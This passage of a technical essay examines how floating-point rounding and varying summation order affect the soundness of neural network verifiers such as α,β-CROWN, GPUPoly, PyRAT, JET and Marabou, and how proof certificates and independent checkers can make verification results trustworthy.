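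| Format | u | Largest possible error in this sum |
|---|---|---|
| Half precision | 2⁻¹¹ | about 9.5 |
| Single precision | 2⁻²⁴ | about 0.0006 |
| Double precision | 2⁻⁵³ | about 0.000000000001 |

The error bound is almost useless in half precision, and the formula gives no bound for 2,049 or more terms. Neither of the two verifiers Murray tested could prove anything for networks running in half precision.

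A rigorous verifier also has to allow for rounding in the error bound itself, for example by rounding the sum of absolute values upwards. It must rule out overflow and add a tiny allowance for products too small for the format's normal range. In a deep network the errors compound, because the coefficients from one matrix product enter the next. Tracking all this by formula is laborious, so many rigorous programs use arithmetic that bounds the errors automatically.

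### Outward rounding

Interval arithmetic replaces each number with a lower and an upper bound on its exact value. After every operation, the computer rounds the lower bound down and the upper bound up, which is known as outward rounding. The exact value therefore always stays within its interval, so the final interval contains the exact sum regardless of the order of addition.

The four terms 1, 2⁻²⁴, 2⁻²⁴ and −1, whose exact sum is 2⁻²³, give these intervals in single precision:

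| Step | Left to right | Small terms first |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 + 2⁻²⁴ gives [1, 1 + 2⁻²³] | 2⁻²⁴ + 2⁻²⁴ gives [2⁻²³, 2⁻²³] |
| 2 | adding 2⁻²⁴ gives [1, 1 + 2⁻²²] | adding 1 gives [1 + 2⁻²³, 1 + 2⁻²³] |
| 3 | subtracting 1 gives [0, 2⁻²²] | subtracting 1 gives [2⁻²³, 2⁻²³] |
| Lower end above zero? | no | yes |

Both final intervals contain the exact sum, but only the second gives a proof.

The second interval does not contain 0, although a program that adds the same terms from left to right with ordinary rounding gets exactly 0. An interval computed in one order always contains the exact sum, but it may not contain the rounded result from another order. Outward rounding is therefore enough to make the verifier sound for the network in exact arithmetic, but to be sound for the deployed network, the verifier must also allow for the network's own rounding.

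### GPUPoly, PyRAT and JET

*Scaling Polyhedral Neural Network Verification on GPUs* (Müller, Serre and colleagues, 2020) showed that outward rounding is practical on a GPU. Its verifier, GPUPoly, propagates linear bounds backward through the network much as α,β-CROWN does, but it does not tune α, and it stores each coefficient as an interval. Standard matrix libraries cannot round outward, so the team wrote its own matrix multiplication code. The intervals doubled memory use and more than doubled the number of operations, but GPUPoly could still prove robustness for a 34-layer network with about a million neurons in about 34.5 milliseconds.

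GPUPoly's developers claimed that it is sound for every rounding mode and every order of operations, including those the deployed network uses. To cover the network's rounding, GPUPoly widens each product to the next representable number on either side before adding it. This is enough in the four-term example, where the widened interval includes 0. Murray, who examined the code, explains that the method works when the network adds in the same order and precision as GPUPoly, because the network's partial sums then stay inside GPUPoly's intervals. For other orders, Murray takes the developers' claim as given.

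PyRAT, a verifier from the French research institute CEA-List, came third in VNN-COMP 2026. *Neural Network Verification with PyRAT* (2024) describes a sound mode that chooses the most pessimistic rounding for each operation. This guarantees that PyRAT's results are sound for the network in exact arithmetic, but the mode works only on a CPU, and users can switch it off for speed. On a GPU, PyRAT relies on PyTorch, which gives programs no control over rounding direction, according to Tsao and Talbot in *Towards Continuous Constraint Programming for Sound Neural Network Verification*. The limitation comes from PyTorch, since NVIDIA GPUs have instructions that round up or down, and GPUPoly uses them. In the 2026 competition report by Ladner and colleagues, PyRAT's team still limits its claim of floating-point soundness to CPUs.

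PyRAT's sound CPU mode finished only one of nine test queries within the limit of five minutes each. Tsao and Talbot attribute this to the time the processor spends switching between rounding modes. The GPU version finished three but got two of them wrong.

JET, which Tsao and Talbot presented in 2026, rounds outward on both CPUs and GPUs. It treats verification as a search for a counterexample. Every weighted sum, every ReLU and the requirement that the property fail become constraints. JET gives each quantity an interval and uses the constraints to shrink the intervals, working from inputs to outputs and back.

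The invented margin f = max(0, z) − 0.5z + 0.2, with z between −1 and 2, shows the benefit of working backwards. Plain interval arithmetic puts max(0, z) between 0 and 2 and −0.5z between −1 and 0.5, so it gives a lower bound of −0.8 and no proof. A counterexample, however, would need 0.5z to be at least max(0, z) + 0.2. The constraints then exclude one range after another:

1. max(0, z) is at least 0, so z must be at least 0.4.
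2. max(0, z) is then at least 0.4, so z must be at least 1.2.
3. max(0, z) is then at least 1.2, so z must be at least 2.8, which is outside the permitted range.

No value of z is left, so the property holds. Outward rounding ensures that no step discards a value the exact constraints allow.

If some values remain, JET tests the midpoint of the input box as a possible counterexample. If the midpoint is not a counterexample, JET halves the widest input interval and continues with both parts. It stops splitting a box once every side is at most 0.000001 wide. If such boxes remain at the end and JET has found no counterexample, it returns "unknown".

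Tsao and Talbot ran JET on the same nine queries, from a benchmark of small networks with known answers. On both the CPU and the GPU, JET found two counterexamples, both correct, and timed out on the other seven queries. It never returned "verified", so the experiment did not test the soundness of its proofs. Their soundness depends on the mathematics of outward rounding and on the code being correct. Tsao and Talbot suspect that JET slows down on larger networks because it breaks each weighted sum into many small constraints, or because plain intervals are too loose. Unlike α,β-CROWN's linear coefficients, intervals do not record how neurons depend on one another.

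### Accepting results within a tolerance

Yao and colleagues apply a similar idea to clients who pay a company to run a neural network on unknown hardware. Their system, TAO, lets another participant, the challenger, recompute the result and dispute it if the two results differ by more than a tolerance. TAO can set this tolerance in two ways for each operation, such as a matrix product or a convolution.

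The theoretical tolerance comes from the same γ as the error bound above. To set the empirical tolerance, the team ran each network on 50 inputs and four GPU models, recorded the largest differences between any two GPUs, and multiplied them by three.

| Network | Measured differences | Worst-case bounds |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-large (language) | at most 10⁻⁶ for 80% of operations | around 10⁻³ for 69% of operations |
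| Qwen3-8B (language) | mostly 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | mostly 10⁻³ to 10⁻² |
| ResNet-152 (images) | around 10⁻⁵ | around 10⁻⁵, with some much larger |

The empirical thresholds worked better than the worst-case bounds for detecting fraud. They rejected no honest result in tests on 1,000 inputs. The team also tried to change the networks' answers by altering intermediate results within the tolerance. No attack within the empirical thresholds succeeded, even when the team tripled the thresholds. Within the worst-case bounds, up to 58.6% of attacks on BERT-large and 12.6% on Qwen3-8B succeeded, depending on the target, but none on ResNet-152.

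A proof, however, needs the worst-case bound, because measurements on 50 inputs and four GPUs don't limit the error on another input or a fifth GPU. The measurements also compare the GPUs with one another, not with the exact result, so if all four lose the same small terms, the measured difference is zero even though all four results are wrong.

Yao and colleagues also use a probabilistic version of the error bound, which replaces n − 1 with roughly four times its square root. For 1,000 terms, this version is about eight times tighter. It holds with a probability of at least 99.93% if rounding errors behave randomly. This guarantee is too weak for a large search, because an average of up to 335 out of 500,000 sums could fall outside the bound.

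A verifier also has to use the tolerance differently than TAO does. TAO accepts a result within the tolerance of another, so a looser tolerance admits more errors. A verifier subtracts the error bound from its computed lower bound, so a looser error bound makes it miss some proofs but never makes it accept a false one. Suppose two runs compute lower bounds of 0.0002 and −0.0001. With a tolerance of 0.0006, TAO's rule would treat them as the same result, but a verifier with an error bound of 0.0006 would accept neither as a proof.

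### How many proofs the error bound costs

If the exact minimum of the margin is 0.0003 and the error bound is 0.0006, the property is true, but a verifier that allows for rounding may never be able to prove it. Splitting the query further does not change the minimum, so the verifier has to leave cases this close undecided, even with unlimited time.

Murray measured the loss for GPUPoly and for a new verifier, which computes how fast the margin can change per unit of distance from the tested image. The new verifier proves robustness if the computed margin exceeds the largest possible drop within the permitted distance plus an allowance for the network's rounding. This allowance makes the verifier sound for the network as deployed. For each network and tool, the table shows the percentage of test images that the network classifies correctly and the tool proves robust.

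| Images | GPUPoly, without network rounding | GPUPoly, single precision | Murray, without network rounding | Murray, single precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 97.09 | 90.46 | 95.40 | 95.31 |
| Fashion MNIST (clothing) | 49.43 | 0.02 | 79.54 | 79.08 |
| CIFAR-10 (objects) | 41.26 | 0.02 | 35.95 | 27.52 |
| EMNIST (62 characters) | 74.46 | 0.00 | 75.37 | 75.01 |
| EMNIST (47 characters) | 54.54 | 0.00 | 71.25 | 70.06 |

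GPUPoly allows a smaller set of changes to each image, so its percentages can be compared only with each other. Part of its loss comes from its own arithmetic, which also runs in single precision in this test. When Murray kept that arithmetic in double precision and accounted only for single-precision rounding of the network's products, GPUPoly recovered to 52.13% on the 62-character set but only to 3.00% on CIFAR-10.

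The size of the loss thus depends heavily on how a verifier accounts for rounding. GPUPoly adds an allowance to every product, and these allowances grow as they pass through the layers. Murray's verifier adds one allowance to the final margin. It can tighten this allowance by also running the network in double precision and measuring how much the single-precision result differs. Without these measurements, it would have proved only 16.96% of the CIFAR-10 images robust. The comparison somewhat favours Murray's verifier, because the networks were trained with a method designed for this type of proof.

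Double precision largely removes the problem. Neither tool lost a proof when both the verifier and the network ran in double precision. That helps only if the developers are willing to deploy the network in double precision, which takes twice the memory. If the guarantee concerns the network in exact arithmetic, they can deploy it in any format and use double precision only in the verifier, which α,β-CROWN already supports.

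### Different verdicts that are all correct

A sound verifier can return "verified" on one run and "unknown" on the next. Both answers are correct, but an authority that repeats the run and gets "unknown" has not confirmed the proof. Defenders of this view can answer that the original proof still stands, because "unknown" is not evidence against the property. A proof found on the tenth attempt is also as good as one found on the first. This holds only if the verifier is truly sound. If it had a one-in-1,000 chance of a false proof on each run, an applicant who repeated the run 100 times would have almost a 10% chance of getting one.

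The error bound can also show when another order of addition could change the outcome. In the sum of 1,000 terms, where the error bound is 0.0006, a computed value of 0.001 proves that the exact value is at least 0.0004, but a different order could still return −0.0002 and fail to prove the property. If the first run computes more than 0.0018, three times the error bound, every other order also gives more than 0.0006 and proves the property. An applicant could report that every bound in the final search tree has this margin. That would guarantee that another run can recover the same proof from the same tree, but not that its search would find the tree in time.

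A more serious weakness is that a program that always returned "unknown" would meet this standard, because it would never be wrong. An authority that accepts varying outputs therefore also needs to check how often the verifier reaches an answer, for example on a fixed set of queries with known results.

### Fast verifiers without an error bound

Most fast verifiers do not meet this view's central condition, that every possible output is correct. Murray lists α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT, Marabou, nnenum, CORA and NNV among the tools that assume exact arithmetic both in the network and in their own computations. In 2020, *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* showed that this assumption led to false proofs in two verifiers. An applicant who uses α,β-CROWN today therefore cannot rely only on the theorem that every permitted α and β is safe.

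Adding an error bound is feasible but takes work. Yao and colleagues have written error formulas for 36 common PyTorch operations, including matrix products and convolutions. They compute the bounds in double precision but ignore the small rounding errors in that computation. A verifier would have to account for those errors and also carry the bounds from one operation to the next, which Yao and colleagues don't do because they consider it impractical for deep networks.

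However, it would need rigorous arithmetic only for the lower bounds that close subproblems and the inner limits l and u they depend on. Rounding in the gradients for α and β, or in the scores for choosing a neuron, can lengthen the search but cannot make a false property look true.

The guarantee also depends on the hardware following the assumed rounding rules. The formula for γ assumes that each addition rounds to the nearest representable number, but tensor cores cut off surplus digits and TF32 rounds the inputs much more coarsely. Murray leaves fused operations and hardware-specific kernels to future work. Yao and colleagues turned off TF32 and turned on PyTorch's deterministic settings, even though their system tolerates variation. The deterministic settings slowed Qwen3-8B by only 0.3%.

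## The view that a result should be checked instead of the run repeated

Finding a proof takes far more work than checking one. α,β-CROWN tries up to 50 settings of α and β on each subproblem it visits, but the proof needs only one working setting for each subproblem at the end of the search tree. If the verifier saves those settings, a much smaller program, called a checker, can confirm the verdict without searching. The saved data are called a certificate, and recomputing the verdict from them is called a replay.

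The search doesn't need to be deterministic, because nobody has to repeat it. It can run on any GPU, with atomic additions and any batch size. Only the checker has to be deterministic, and it does so little work that it can run on an ordinary CPU with outward rounding. An authority could recompile it for a new machine 20 years later, when the applicant's GPU no longer works.

An applicant also gains nothing by rerunning a faulty verifier until it returns a false proof, because a sound checker would reject that proof. Aviation guidance doesn't require qualification for a tool whose output another activity independently verifies, so the applicant could concentrate on qualifying the checker, which is a much smaller task. In *Generating and Checking DNN Verification Proofs*, Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer put verifiers at more than 20,000 lines of code and their own checker at about 800.

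### What a certificate contains

For a "violated" verdict, the certificate is the counterexample input. The checker runs the network on it and checks the output. A "verified" verdict normally comes with no evidence. VNN-COMP follows the same pattern, with Ladner and colleagues putting the burden of proof on the tool that answered "violated" when two tools disagree. The competition's organisers have named proofs for "verified" results as a longer-term goal.

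A certificate for a "verified" verdict from α,β-CROWN would need the following:

| Saved item | What the checker does with it |
|---|---|
| Hashes of the network and property files | confirms that the certificate belongs to this query |
| Splits that lead to each final subproblem | checks that the final subproblems cover the whole input set |
| One α for each unstable neuron not yet split | rebuilds the lower line, after checking that α is between 0 and 1 |
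| One β for each split | corrects the bound for the split, after checking that β is not negative |
| α values for the inner limits l and u | recomputes the limits |

The checker has to recompute the limits l and u because a false limit would make the enclosing lines invalid. It can ignore everything else: the bounds, the branching scores, the batches and all the subproblems that the verifier split further.

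Other verifiers can use the same general form. *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances* (2026) sorts verifiers into four types by the evidence they construct. One type constructs a finite cover of the input set with a bound on each part, and another constructs a proof that no combination of active and inactive neurons is consistent with a counterexample.

### Replaying a tree with three final subproblems

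Take an invented margin with one input x between −1 and 1 and three ReLU neurons:

f(x) = 0.7 − x − max(0, x + 0.5) + 4 max(0, x) − 4 max(0, x − 0.5).

Call the neurons P, Q and R, with weighted sums x + 0.5, x and x − 0.5. The true minimum of f is 0.2, but the best bound without splitting is −1.05. The verifier therefore splits on P. This settles the half with P < 0, and a further split on R settles the rest. The replay has four steps:

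1. **Check the cover.** The subproblems "P ≥ 0, R < 0" and "P ≥ 0, R ≥ 0" differ only in their last split, so together they cover the half with P ≥ 0. Adding "P < 0" covers the whole input set. If the file left out any of the three, the checker could not complete this step and would reject the certificate.
2. **Recompute the inner limits.** Over the whole input range, P lies between −0.5 and 1.5, Q between −1 and 1, and R between −1.5 and 0.5.
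3. **Rebuild each lower function.** In the subproblem with P < 0, P outputs zero. Q has a positive weight, so the checker uses its lower line with the saved α of 0, which is also zero. R has a negative weight, so the checker uses its upper line, 0.25(x + 1). It then adds βP with the saved β of 2. The result is 0.7 − x − (x + 1) + 2(x + 0.5), which equals 0.7 for every x.
4. **Take the minimum.** The checker finds the smallest value of each lower function for x between −1 and 1 and confirms that it is above zero.

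| Final subproblem | α for Q | β | Lower function | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P < 0 | 0 | 2 for P | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| P ≥ 0, R < 0 | 0.5 | 0 for P and R | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| P ≥ 0, R ≥ 0 | 1 | 0 for P and R | 2.2 − 2x | 0.2 |

With outward rounding in double precision, the computed bounds would be lower by less than 10⁻¹⁴, so all three would still be above zero.

A GPU whose rounding varies might save an α of 0.5000001 instead of 0.5 for the second subproblem. The bound would then be 0.1999996, which proves the property just as well. If a fault changed this α to 0.4, the bound would fall to −0.2 and the checker would reject the certificate. No error in the saved parameters can make a correct checker accept a false property, because every permitted α and β gives a valid bound and the checker accounts for its own rounding.

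### Storage and checking time

In a hypothetical example, a tree has 100,000 final subproblems, which lie 20 splits deep on average, and the network has 2,000 unstable neurons. Every α and β takes 4 bytes. For each split, the neuron's number and the split's direction together take another 4 bytes.

| Contents of the certificate | Size |
|---|---|
| Splits only | 8 MB |
| Splits and β, with one set of α for the whole tree | 16 MB |
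| Splits and β, with separate α for every final subproblem | about 816 MB |

If every unstable neuron has one set of α values for its lower limit and another for its upper limit, these add at most 32 MB, stored once for the whole tree. This assumes the checker can establish the limits of the stable neurons without tuned values. Even the largest version fits easily on a laptop. Almost all of its size comes from the α values. Sharing one set would save space, but it would loosen many bounds, and some might no longer be above zero.

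A tree with 100,000 final subproblems has 199,999 subproblems in all. The search takes up to 50 steps on each, so it may compute about 10 million bounds. The replay computes 100,000, or 1% as many, not counting the inner limits. If each bound takes 0.1 seconds on one processor core, the replay takes about 2 hours and 47 minutes. The subproblems are independent, so 64 cores could finish in under three minutes.

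### Proofs from Marabou

Marabou, a verifier based on linear programming, was the first to produce proofs of this general kind. *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (Isac, Barrett and colleagues, 2022) describes how it saves its search tree with a short proof at each leaf. At a leaf, the network and the supposed counterexample form a set of linear equations with limits on each variable. The proof is a list of multipliers, one per equation. The checker multiplies each equation by its multiplier and adds the results, which gives an equation that cannot hold within those limits. In one of the paper's examples, this equation is −x₁ + x₂ + b = 0, where x₁ is at least 2, x₂ is at most 1 and b is at most 0. The left side is then at most −1, so the leaf contains no counterexample. Farkas' lemma, a theorem about linear inequalities, guarantees that suitable multipliers exist whenever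 the constraints contradict each other.

The team tested the method on 180 queries about the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks. Marabou returned "verified" for 113 of them. The checker confirmed every leaf for 97 of these. Across all 113, it rejected 77 of about 1.46 million leaves. The team passed the 77 to cvc5, a solver with more reliable arithmetic, which proved each one in under 20 seconds, so Marabou's verdicts were correct despite the errors in its proofs. Producing the proofs added 5.7% to the running time on average, and checking took 66.5% less time than solving.

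These figures don't cover all of Marabou. Its preprocessing ran before proof production began, and the team turned off the bounding methods that could not yet produce proofs.

Proof size became a problem on longer runs. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks*, a 2025 paper on Marabou's proofs, warns that storing a whole proof may take a lot of memory even for small networks, because the number of splits can grow exponentially with the number of neurons. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, 2025) found that much of this data was unnecessary. Marabou saves every intermediate bound it derives, along with its proof, but the contradictions at the leaves depend on only some of these bounds. The paper's method works backwards from each leaf to find the bounds it needs and deletes the rest.

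| Queries | Average proof size before | After | Average checking time before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu (collision avoidance) | 302,021 | 53,145 | 66.4 s | 8.2 s |
| cersyve (control systems) | 163,592 | 51,493 | 13.8 s | 2.8 s |
| CORA (digit images) | 49,202 | 11,550 | 1,633 s | 365 s |
| MaxLeaky (wine types) | 55,343 | 34,847 | 2.7 s | 1.9 s |
| Robotics (navigation) | 25,550 | 8,027 | 0.32 s | 0.11 s |
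| SafeNLP (text) | 55,067 | 10,063 | 5.9 s | 1.0 s |

Checking a proof is not always faster than running the search. On the CORA queries, checking the original proofs took longer than the average verification run of 1,278 seconds. Shortening the proofs, by reducing the number of multiplier lists, made checking faster than the average run and saved memory. With a limit of 16 GB, the original version ran out of memory on 57 of the 180 ACAS Xu queries. The simplest version of the new method never ran out of memory, although it timed out on 29 queries, and it raised the number of "verified" results from 82 to 107.

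### Proofs that record only the splits

A certificate can be smaller if the checker does more work. The format that Duong and colleagues designed records only which neurons the verifier split and which way each split went, leaving out α, β and all other parameters. For each final subproblem, the checker builds a mixed-integer program and uses Gurobi to determine whether any counterexample satisfies it.

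The team tested this on 400 true properties of 16 networks with up to 3,920 neurons, allowing 1,000 seconds for verification and checking together. The GPU verifier NeuralSAT and the new checker completed 363, while Marabou and its checker completed 70. Part of the gap comes from NeuralSAT being the faster verifier, since the comparison includes verification time.

Most of the trees had fewer than 2,000 final subproblems, and the largest had just over 10,000, far below the average of about 509,600 branches that Wang and colleagues reported for one set of properties. The checker also failed on some small trees because their integer programs were too hard.

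α,β-CROWN does not appear to export a certificate of any kind in its standard version. Its developers' description in the 2026 competition report covers bound propagation, cuts and integer programming but mentions no proof output. Duong and colleagues had to adapt it to write their format. In its best configuration, its proofs had 230 final subproblems on average, compared with 95 for NeuralSAT, but the integer programs were easier. Across two configurations of each verifier, the checker confirmed between 93.7% and 99.4% of the proofs. This is good evidence that α,β-CROWN can record its splits, but it doesn't test a replay from saved α and β.

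### Checkers with proofs of their own

A checker can have bugs too. Marabou's original checker is a C++ program that uses floating-point arithmetic, so it could in principle make the same rounding errors as the verifier. Cordeiro and colleagues argue that a checker has to be more reliable than the verifier it checks.

One way to meet that standard is to write the checker in a proof assistant, a program that checks proofs of theorems about code. In *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification*, Desmartin, Isac and colleagues (2024) rewrote Marabou's checker in Imandra, an industrial proof assistant, with exact arithmetic. They proved that the core of the checker is correct and that splitting a ReLU covers all cases, but left a proof of full soundness to future work. Their checker took about 106 seconds per proof, while the C++ version took 0.05 seconds. A slowdown of about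 2,000 times may be acceptable for a check that an authority runs once, but it would rule out large trees.

*PICID* (Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, 2025) combines the Marabou verifier with a solver for Boolean logic and writes proofs in Alethe, a standard format that several existing checkers can read. The checker used in the paper, Carcara, has no formal proof of correctness, but it calculates with unlimited precision. It accepted over 99.9% of the proofs in tests on networks with up to 1,024 neurons. If PICID finds that one of its own multiplier lists is invalid, it marks that step in the proof as a hole. PICID gave a false "verified" answer on one query, and the proof showed the steps where the error could have started. An authority that repeated the run might well have got the same false answer without that warning.

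Neither of these checkers handles the bound propagation that α,β-CROWN uses. *TorchLean* (2026) presents a framework written in the proof assistant Lean that does. It treats any outside solver as untrusted and checks the certificates the solver produces. According to TorchLean's *CROWN/LiRPA soundness proofs (overview)*, a certificate contains an entry for each operation in the network. The checker recomputes each entry from the earlier ones, using the same rules as α,β-CROWN, including those for α and β. Each rule has a theorem proving that the new entry encloses the true values if the earlier entries do. Applied from the input to the output, these theorems show that an accepted certificate gives a valid bound.

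The theorems are mostly about real numbers, so a checker that runs in floating-point arithmetic needs a further argument about rounding. TorchLean separates results Lean has proved from results it has only replayed and from assumptions about outside software. An applicant would need to give an authority the same breakdown. No published experiment appears to have replayed a large α,β-CROWN tree this way, so the storage and time estimates above remain untested.

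### Close bounds and large files

A bound that was just above zero on the GPU may fall below zero in the checker. For example, if the GPU computes 0.00002 in single precision but the checker, which rounds outward, gets −0.00001, the checker rejects the certificate even though the property may well be true.

If the GPU's bound was positive only because of rounding, the rejection is correct. If the property is nevertheless true, the proof can often be repaired. The checker could adjust α and β for a few more steps or split the subproblem once more, since neither affects soundness. It could also pass the subproblem to a more exact solver, as the Marabou team did with its 77 leaves. The verifier can prevent most such cases by closing a subproblem only when its bound exceeds, say, 0.001, but this makes the search longer and doesn't help if the true minimum is below that threshold.

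Philipp (2026), in *Zero-Trust Formal Methods*, treats such rejections as an acceptable drawback. A checker that rejects a correct certificate leaves a true result unconfirmed, but it never confirms a false one.

Storage is a more serious problem for very large certificates. With separate α for every final subproblem, a tree of 100 million such subproblems would need about 816 GB under the same assumptions. Boolean satisfiability (SAT) solvers face this problem on a larger scale. *Streaming LRAT Certificates into Lean Theorems* (2026) describes checking 174 terabytes of certificates for a geometry problem. The checker read them as the solver produced them, without storing them. To repeat such a check, an authority would have to run the solver again, but the second run could follow a different path and produce a different certificate, as long as the checker accepted it.

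A certificate can also store less, but checking it then takes longer. Two common SAT proof formats differ in this way. A DRAT checker has to search for the earlier facts that justify each step, while an LRAT certificate lists them. A neural network certificate with only the splits resembles DRAT, and one with α and β resembles LRAT.

### Cuts and integer programming

α,β-CROWN can tighten its bounds with cuts, which are extra inequalities that rule out combinations of neuron values. An invalid cut could rule out a real counterexample, so the checker can't accept a cut without a proof. For a cut that BICCOS derives from subproblems it has already closed, the certificate also has to include the proofs of those subproblems. It must rule out circular reasoning too, where two cuts each depend on the other. Marabou's proofs avoid this by numbering the derived bounds in order and letting each one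 depend only on earlier ones.

Two proposals show what proofs of cuts could look like. *Proof-Carrying Verification for ReLU Networks via Rational Certificates* (2025) gives exact checks for learned cuts, storing all multipliers as fractions to avoid rounding. It also proves that a contradiction between linear constraints in d dimensions needs at most d + 1 nonzero multipliers, which limits the size of each proof. *Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification* (2025) treats splits, bounds and shared facts as steps in one proof tree and gives a check for each. Both proposals are supported by theorems and small examples, so it is unclear how well the checks would work on the thousands of cuts in a large run.

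Integer programming is harder to check because α,β-CROWN passes the problem to an outside solver and relies on its answer. An applicant could turn off integer programming and cuts for the run that produces the certificate, but some queries would then take longer or end in "unknown". Another option is to split the affected subproblems further until ordinary bounds are enough. Duong and colleagues have the checker solve the integer programs itself, but this means trusting Gurobi, which uses floating-point arithmetic. They suggest comparing several solvers to guard against errors.

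### What remains to be trusted

Errors in proof checkers are a practical concern. Philipp's study of general-purpose solvers found soundness defects in three checkers, including drat-trim, which checks SAT proofs. It also found a solver whose proofs were valid but refuted a different problem from the one the user had entered. To guard against the same mistake, a neural network checker should read the original network and property files, not a simplified copy from the verifier.

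The study's main remedy is two checkers for most certificate formats. AI agents wrote one in the proof assistant Isabelle and another in the programming language Rust, and different tools verified them. When both run, a false certificate passes only if both wrongly accept it. The two are not fully independent, because the agents that wrote the Rust version had read the Isabelle version. Each checker comes with a list of everything it still relies on, such as the compiler and the code that reads the input files.

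For neural networks, the weakest point of checking may be reading the input files. Cordeiro and colleagues note that the ONNX format has no formal semantics, and that its documentation describes convolution in one sentence, without the mathematics. Two correct checkers could therefore interpret the same file differently. An applicant can reduce this risk by running both interpretations on many inputs and comparing the outputs, though this doesn't prove that they agree on every input. The certificate also covers only the network as computed in exact arithmetic, unless the checker subtracts a further allowance for rounding in the deployed network.

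## Whether numerical variation can lead a verifier to accept a false property

If numerical variation could only turn "verified" into "unknown", it would waste computing time without compromising safety. An authority could rely on a proof from any run, and repeating the run exactly would add little. If variation can also lead a verifier to accept a false property, a single run is weak evidence of safety. Repeating that run deterministically would only reproduce the error, so the evidence would have to come from an error bound or a separate checker.

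### A false proof from five numbers

Suppose a lower bound on the margin is the sum of five single-precision terms: 1, three copies of −2⁻²⁵, and −(1 − 2⁻²⁴). The exact sum is −2⁻²⁵, or about −0.00000003. Suppose also that the bound is tight, so the margin equals −2⁻²⁵ at some permitted input and the property is false.

Single-precision numbers just below 1 are 2⁻²⁴ apart, so 1 − 2⁻²⁵ is halfway between two of them. It rounds to the one whose last binary digit is 0, which is 1.

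| Step | Left to right | Three small terms first |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 − 2⁻²⁵ rounds to 1 | −2⁻²⁵ − 2⁻²⁵ = −2⁻²⁴ |
| 2 | 1 − 2⁻²⁵ rounds to 1 | −2⁻²⁴ − 2⁻²⁵ = −3 × 2⁻²⁵ |
| 3 | 1 − 2⁻²⁵ rounds to 1 | 1 − 3 × 2⁻²⁵ rounds to 1 − 2⁻²³ |
| 4 | 1 − (1 − 2⁻²⁴) = 2⁻²⁴ | (1 − 2⁻²³) − (1 − 2⁻²⁴) = −2⁻²⁴ |
| Lower bound above zero? | yes, a false proof | no |

These terms can be added one at a time in 20 distinct orders. Four give a positive total, six give exactly 0 and ten give a negative total. If a GPU used atomic additions and every order were equally likely, the verifier would accept the false property in one run in five. With a fixed order, every run would give the same answer, which could still be wrong. An error bound that covers every order is about 2⁻²¹ for this sum, and a verifier that subtracted it from the total would never accept the property.

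### How close to zero the margin has to be

If a property is false, the margin is zero or negative at some permitted input, and so is every valid lower bound for the subproblem containing that input. The verifier can accept the property only if rounding error lifts that bound above zero. Rounding errors in single precision are usually tiny, so a network that fails by 0.5 is unlikely to pass. Loose bounds also protect against false proofs. If the true minimum is −0.000001 but the verifier's bound is −0.3, rounding will not raise the bound above zero. Branch and bound gradually removes this protection because it keeps splitting subproblems until the bounds are tight.

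The risk is therefore highest when the true minimum is very close to zero or when a network's intermediate values are large enough to cause large rounding errors, and researchers have exploited both conditions.

### Ordinary networks, with inputs chosen at the edge

Kai Jia and Martin Rinard searched systematically for false proofs in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*. They trained two small convolutional networks with a common method for robust classifiers, one on handwritten digits (the MNIST images) and one on photographs of objects (CIFAR-10). Their main target was MIPVerify, a verifier that turns each query into an integer program for Gurobi. The attack has three steps:

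1. Darken an image until MIPVerify only just returns "verified". Reducing the brightness by another ten-millionth of the original would lose the proof.
2. Use MIPVerify to find the permitted image with the smallest margin.
3. Change that image's pixels at random, by up to 0.0000002 at a time, until the network's own rounding errors push it into the wrong class.

Jia and Rinard tried this on 32 images per network, using five ways of computing a convolution in PyTorch. They succeeded in 82 of the 320 cases.

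| Convolution method | False proofs, digits (of 32) | False proofs, objects (of 32) |
|---|---|---|
| CPU, matrix product | 2 | 16 |
| CPU, default | 3 | 12 |
| GPU, matrix product | 1 | 7 |
| GPU, cuDNN's implicit matrix product | 3 | 6 |
| GPU, cuDNN's Winograd algorithm | 7 | 25 |

The Winograd algorithm is faster than the others but rounds less accurately, and it was the easiest to exploit, as one would expect if rounding error makes the attack possible. The attackers used ordinary networks but tuned each image until the property could only just be proved.

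Jia and Rinard also ran CROWN, the bounding method from which α,β-CROWN developed, on the digit images. CROWN proved 29 of the 32 original images robust but none of the darkened ones, because its bounds were too loose for images so close to the limit of robustness. α,β-CROWN has tighter bounds and splits the problem into smaller ones, so it probably has less of this accidental protection against accepting a false property.

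Murray looked for false proofs from a different kind of tool, a robustness certifier by Tobler and colleagues. That certifier has a machine-checked proof of correctness and calculates with exact fractions, so only rounding in the network itself can make its results false. In one search, Murray allowed any input and any radius, and stopped after finding 30 counterexamples for each of three image classifiers. The radii were between about 0.00000004 and 0.000002 in single precision, far too small to matter in practice, but reached about 0.009 in half precision.

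Murray then searched as a user of the certifier might, with real test images, whole-number pixel values and the standard radii of 0.141 to 0.3, and found no false proof among roughly 22,500 certified images. This is the best evidence so far on ordinary networks, but the search can miss counterexamples, and the certifier's bounds are looser than those of a full branch-and-bound run. Even with a perfect search and independent images, finding none in 22,500 would only show, with 95% confidence, that the rate of false proofs is below about one in 7,500.

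### Sound for the exact network, unsound for the deployed one

Szász and colleagues call a verifier theoretically sound if its bounds hold for the network in exact arithmetic, and practically sound if they hold for every output the deployed network could return. On a GPU that adds numbers in a varying order, one input can have several possible outputs, and all of them have to satisfy the property. This requirement resembles the FAA's wider reading of determinism, but it applies to the network itself rather than to a tool's output.

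The four-term example of outward rounding showed that an interval computed in one order may not contain the network's rounded result when it is computed in another. The team proved that this can happen in any IEEE 754 rounding mode when the order can vary, so outward rounding alone does not guarantee practical soundness.

If the deployed network always adds in one known order, a verifier can avoid the problem by following that order at the same precision. Determinism is therefore more useful in the deployed network than in the verifier. An aircraft system with fixed hardware and software might well be deterministic, but the verifier's developers would need to know every detail of its implementation.

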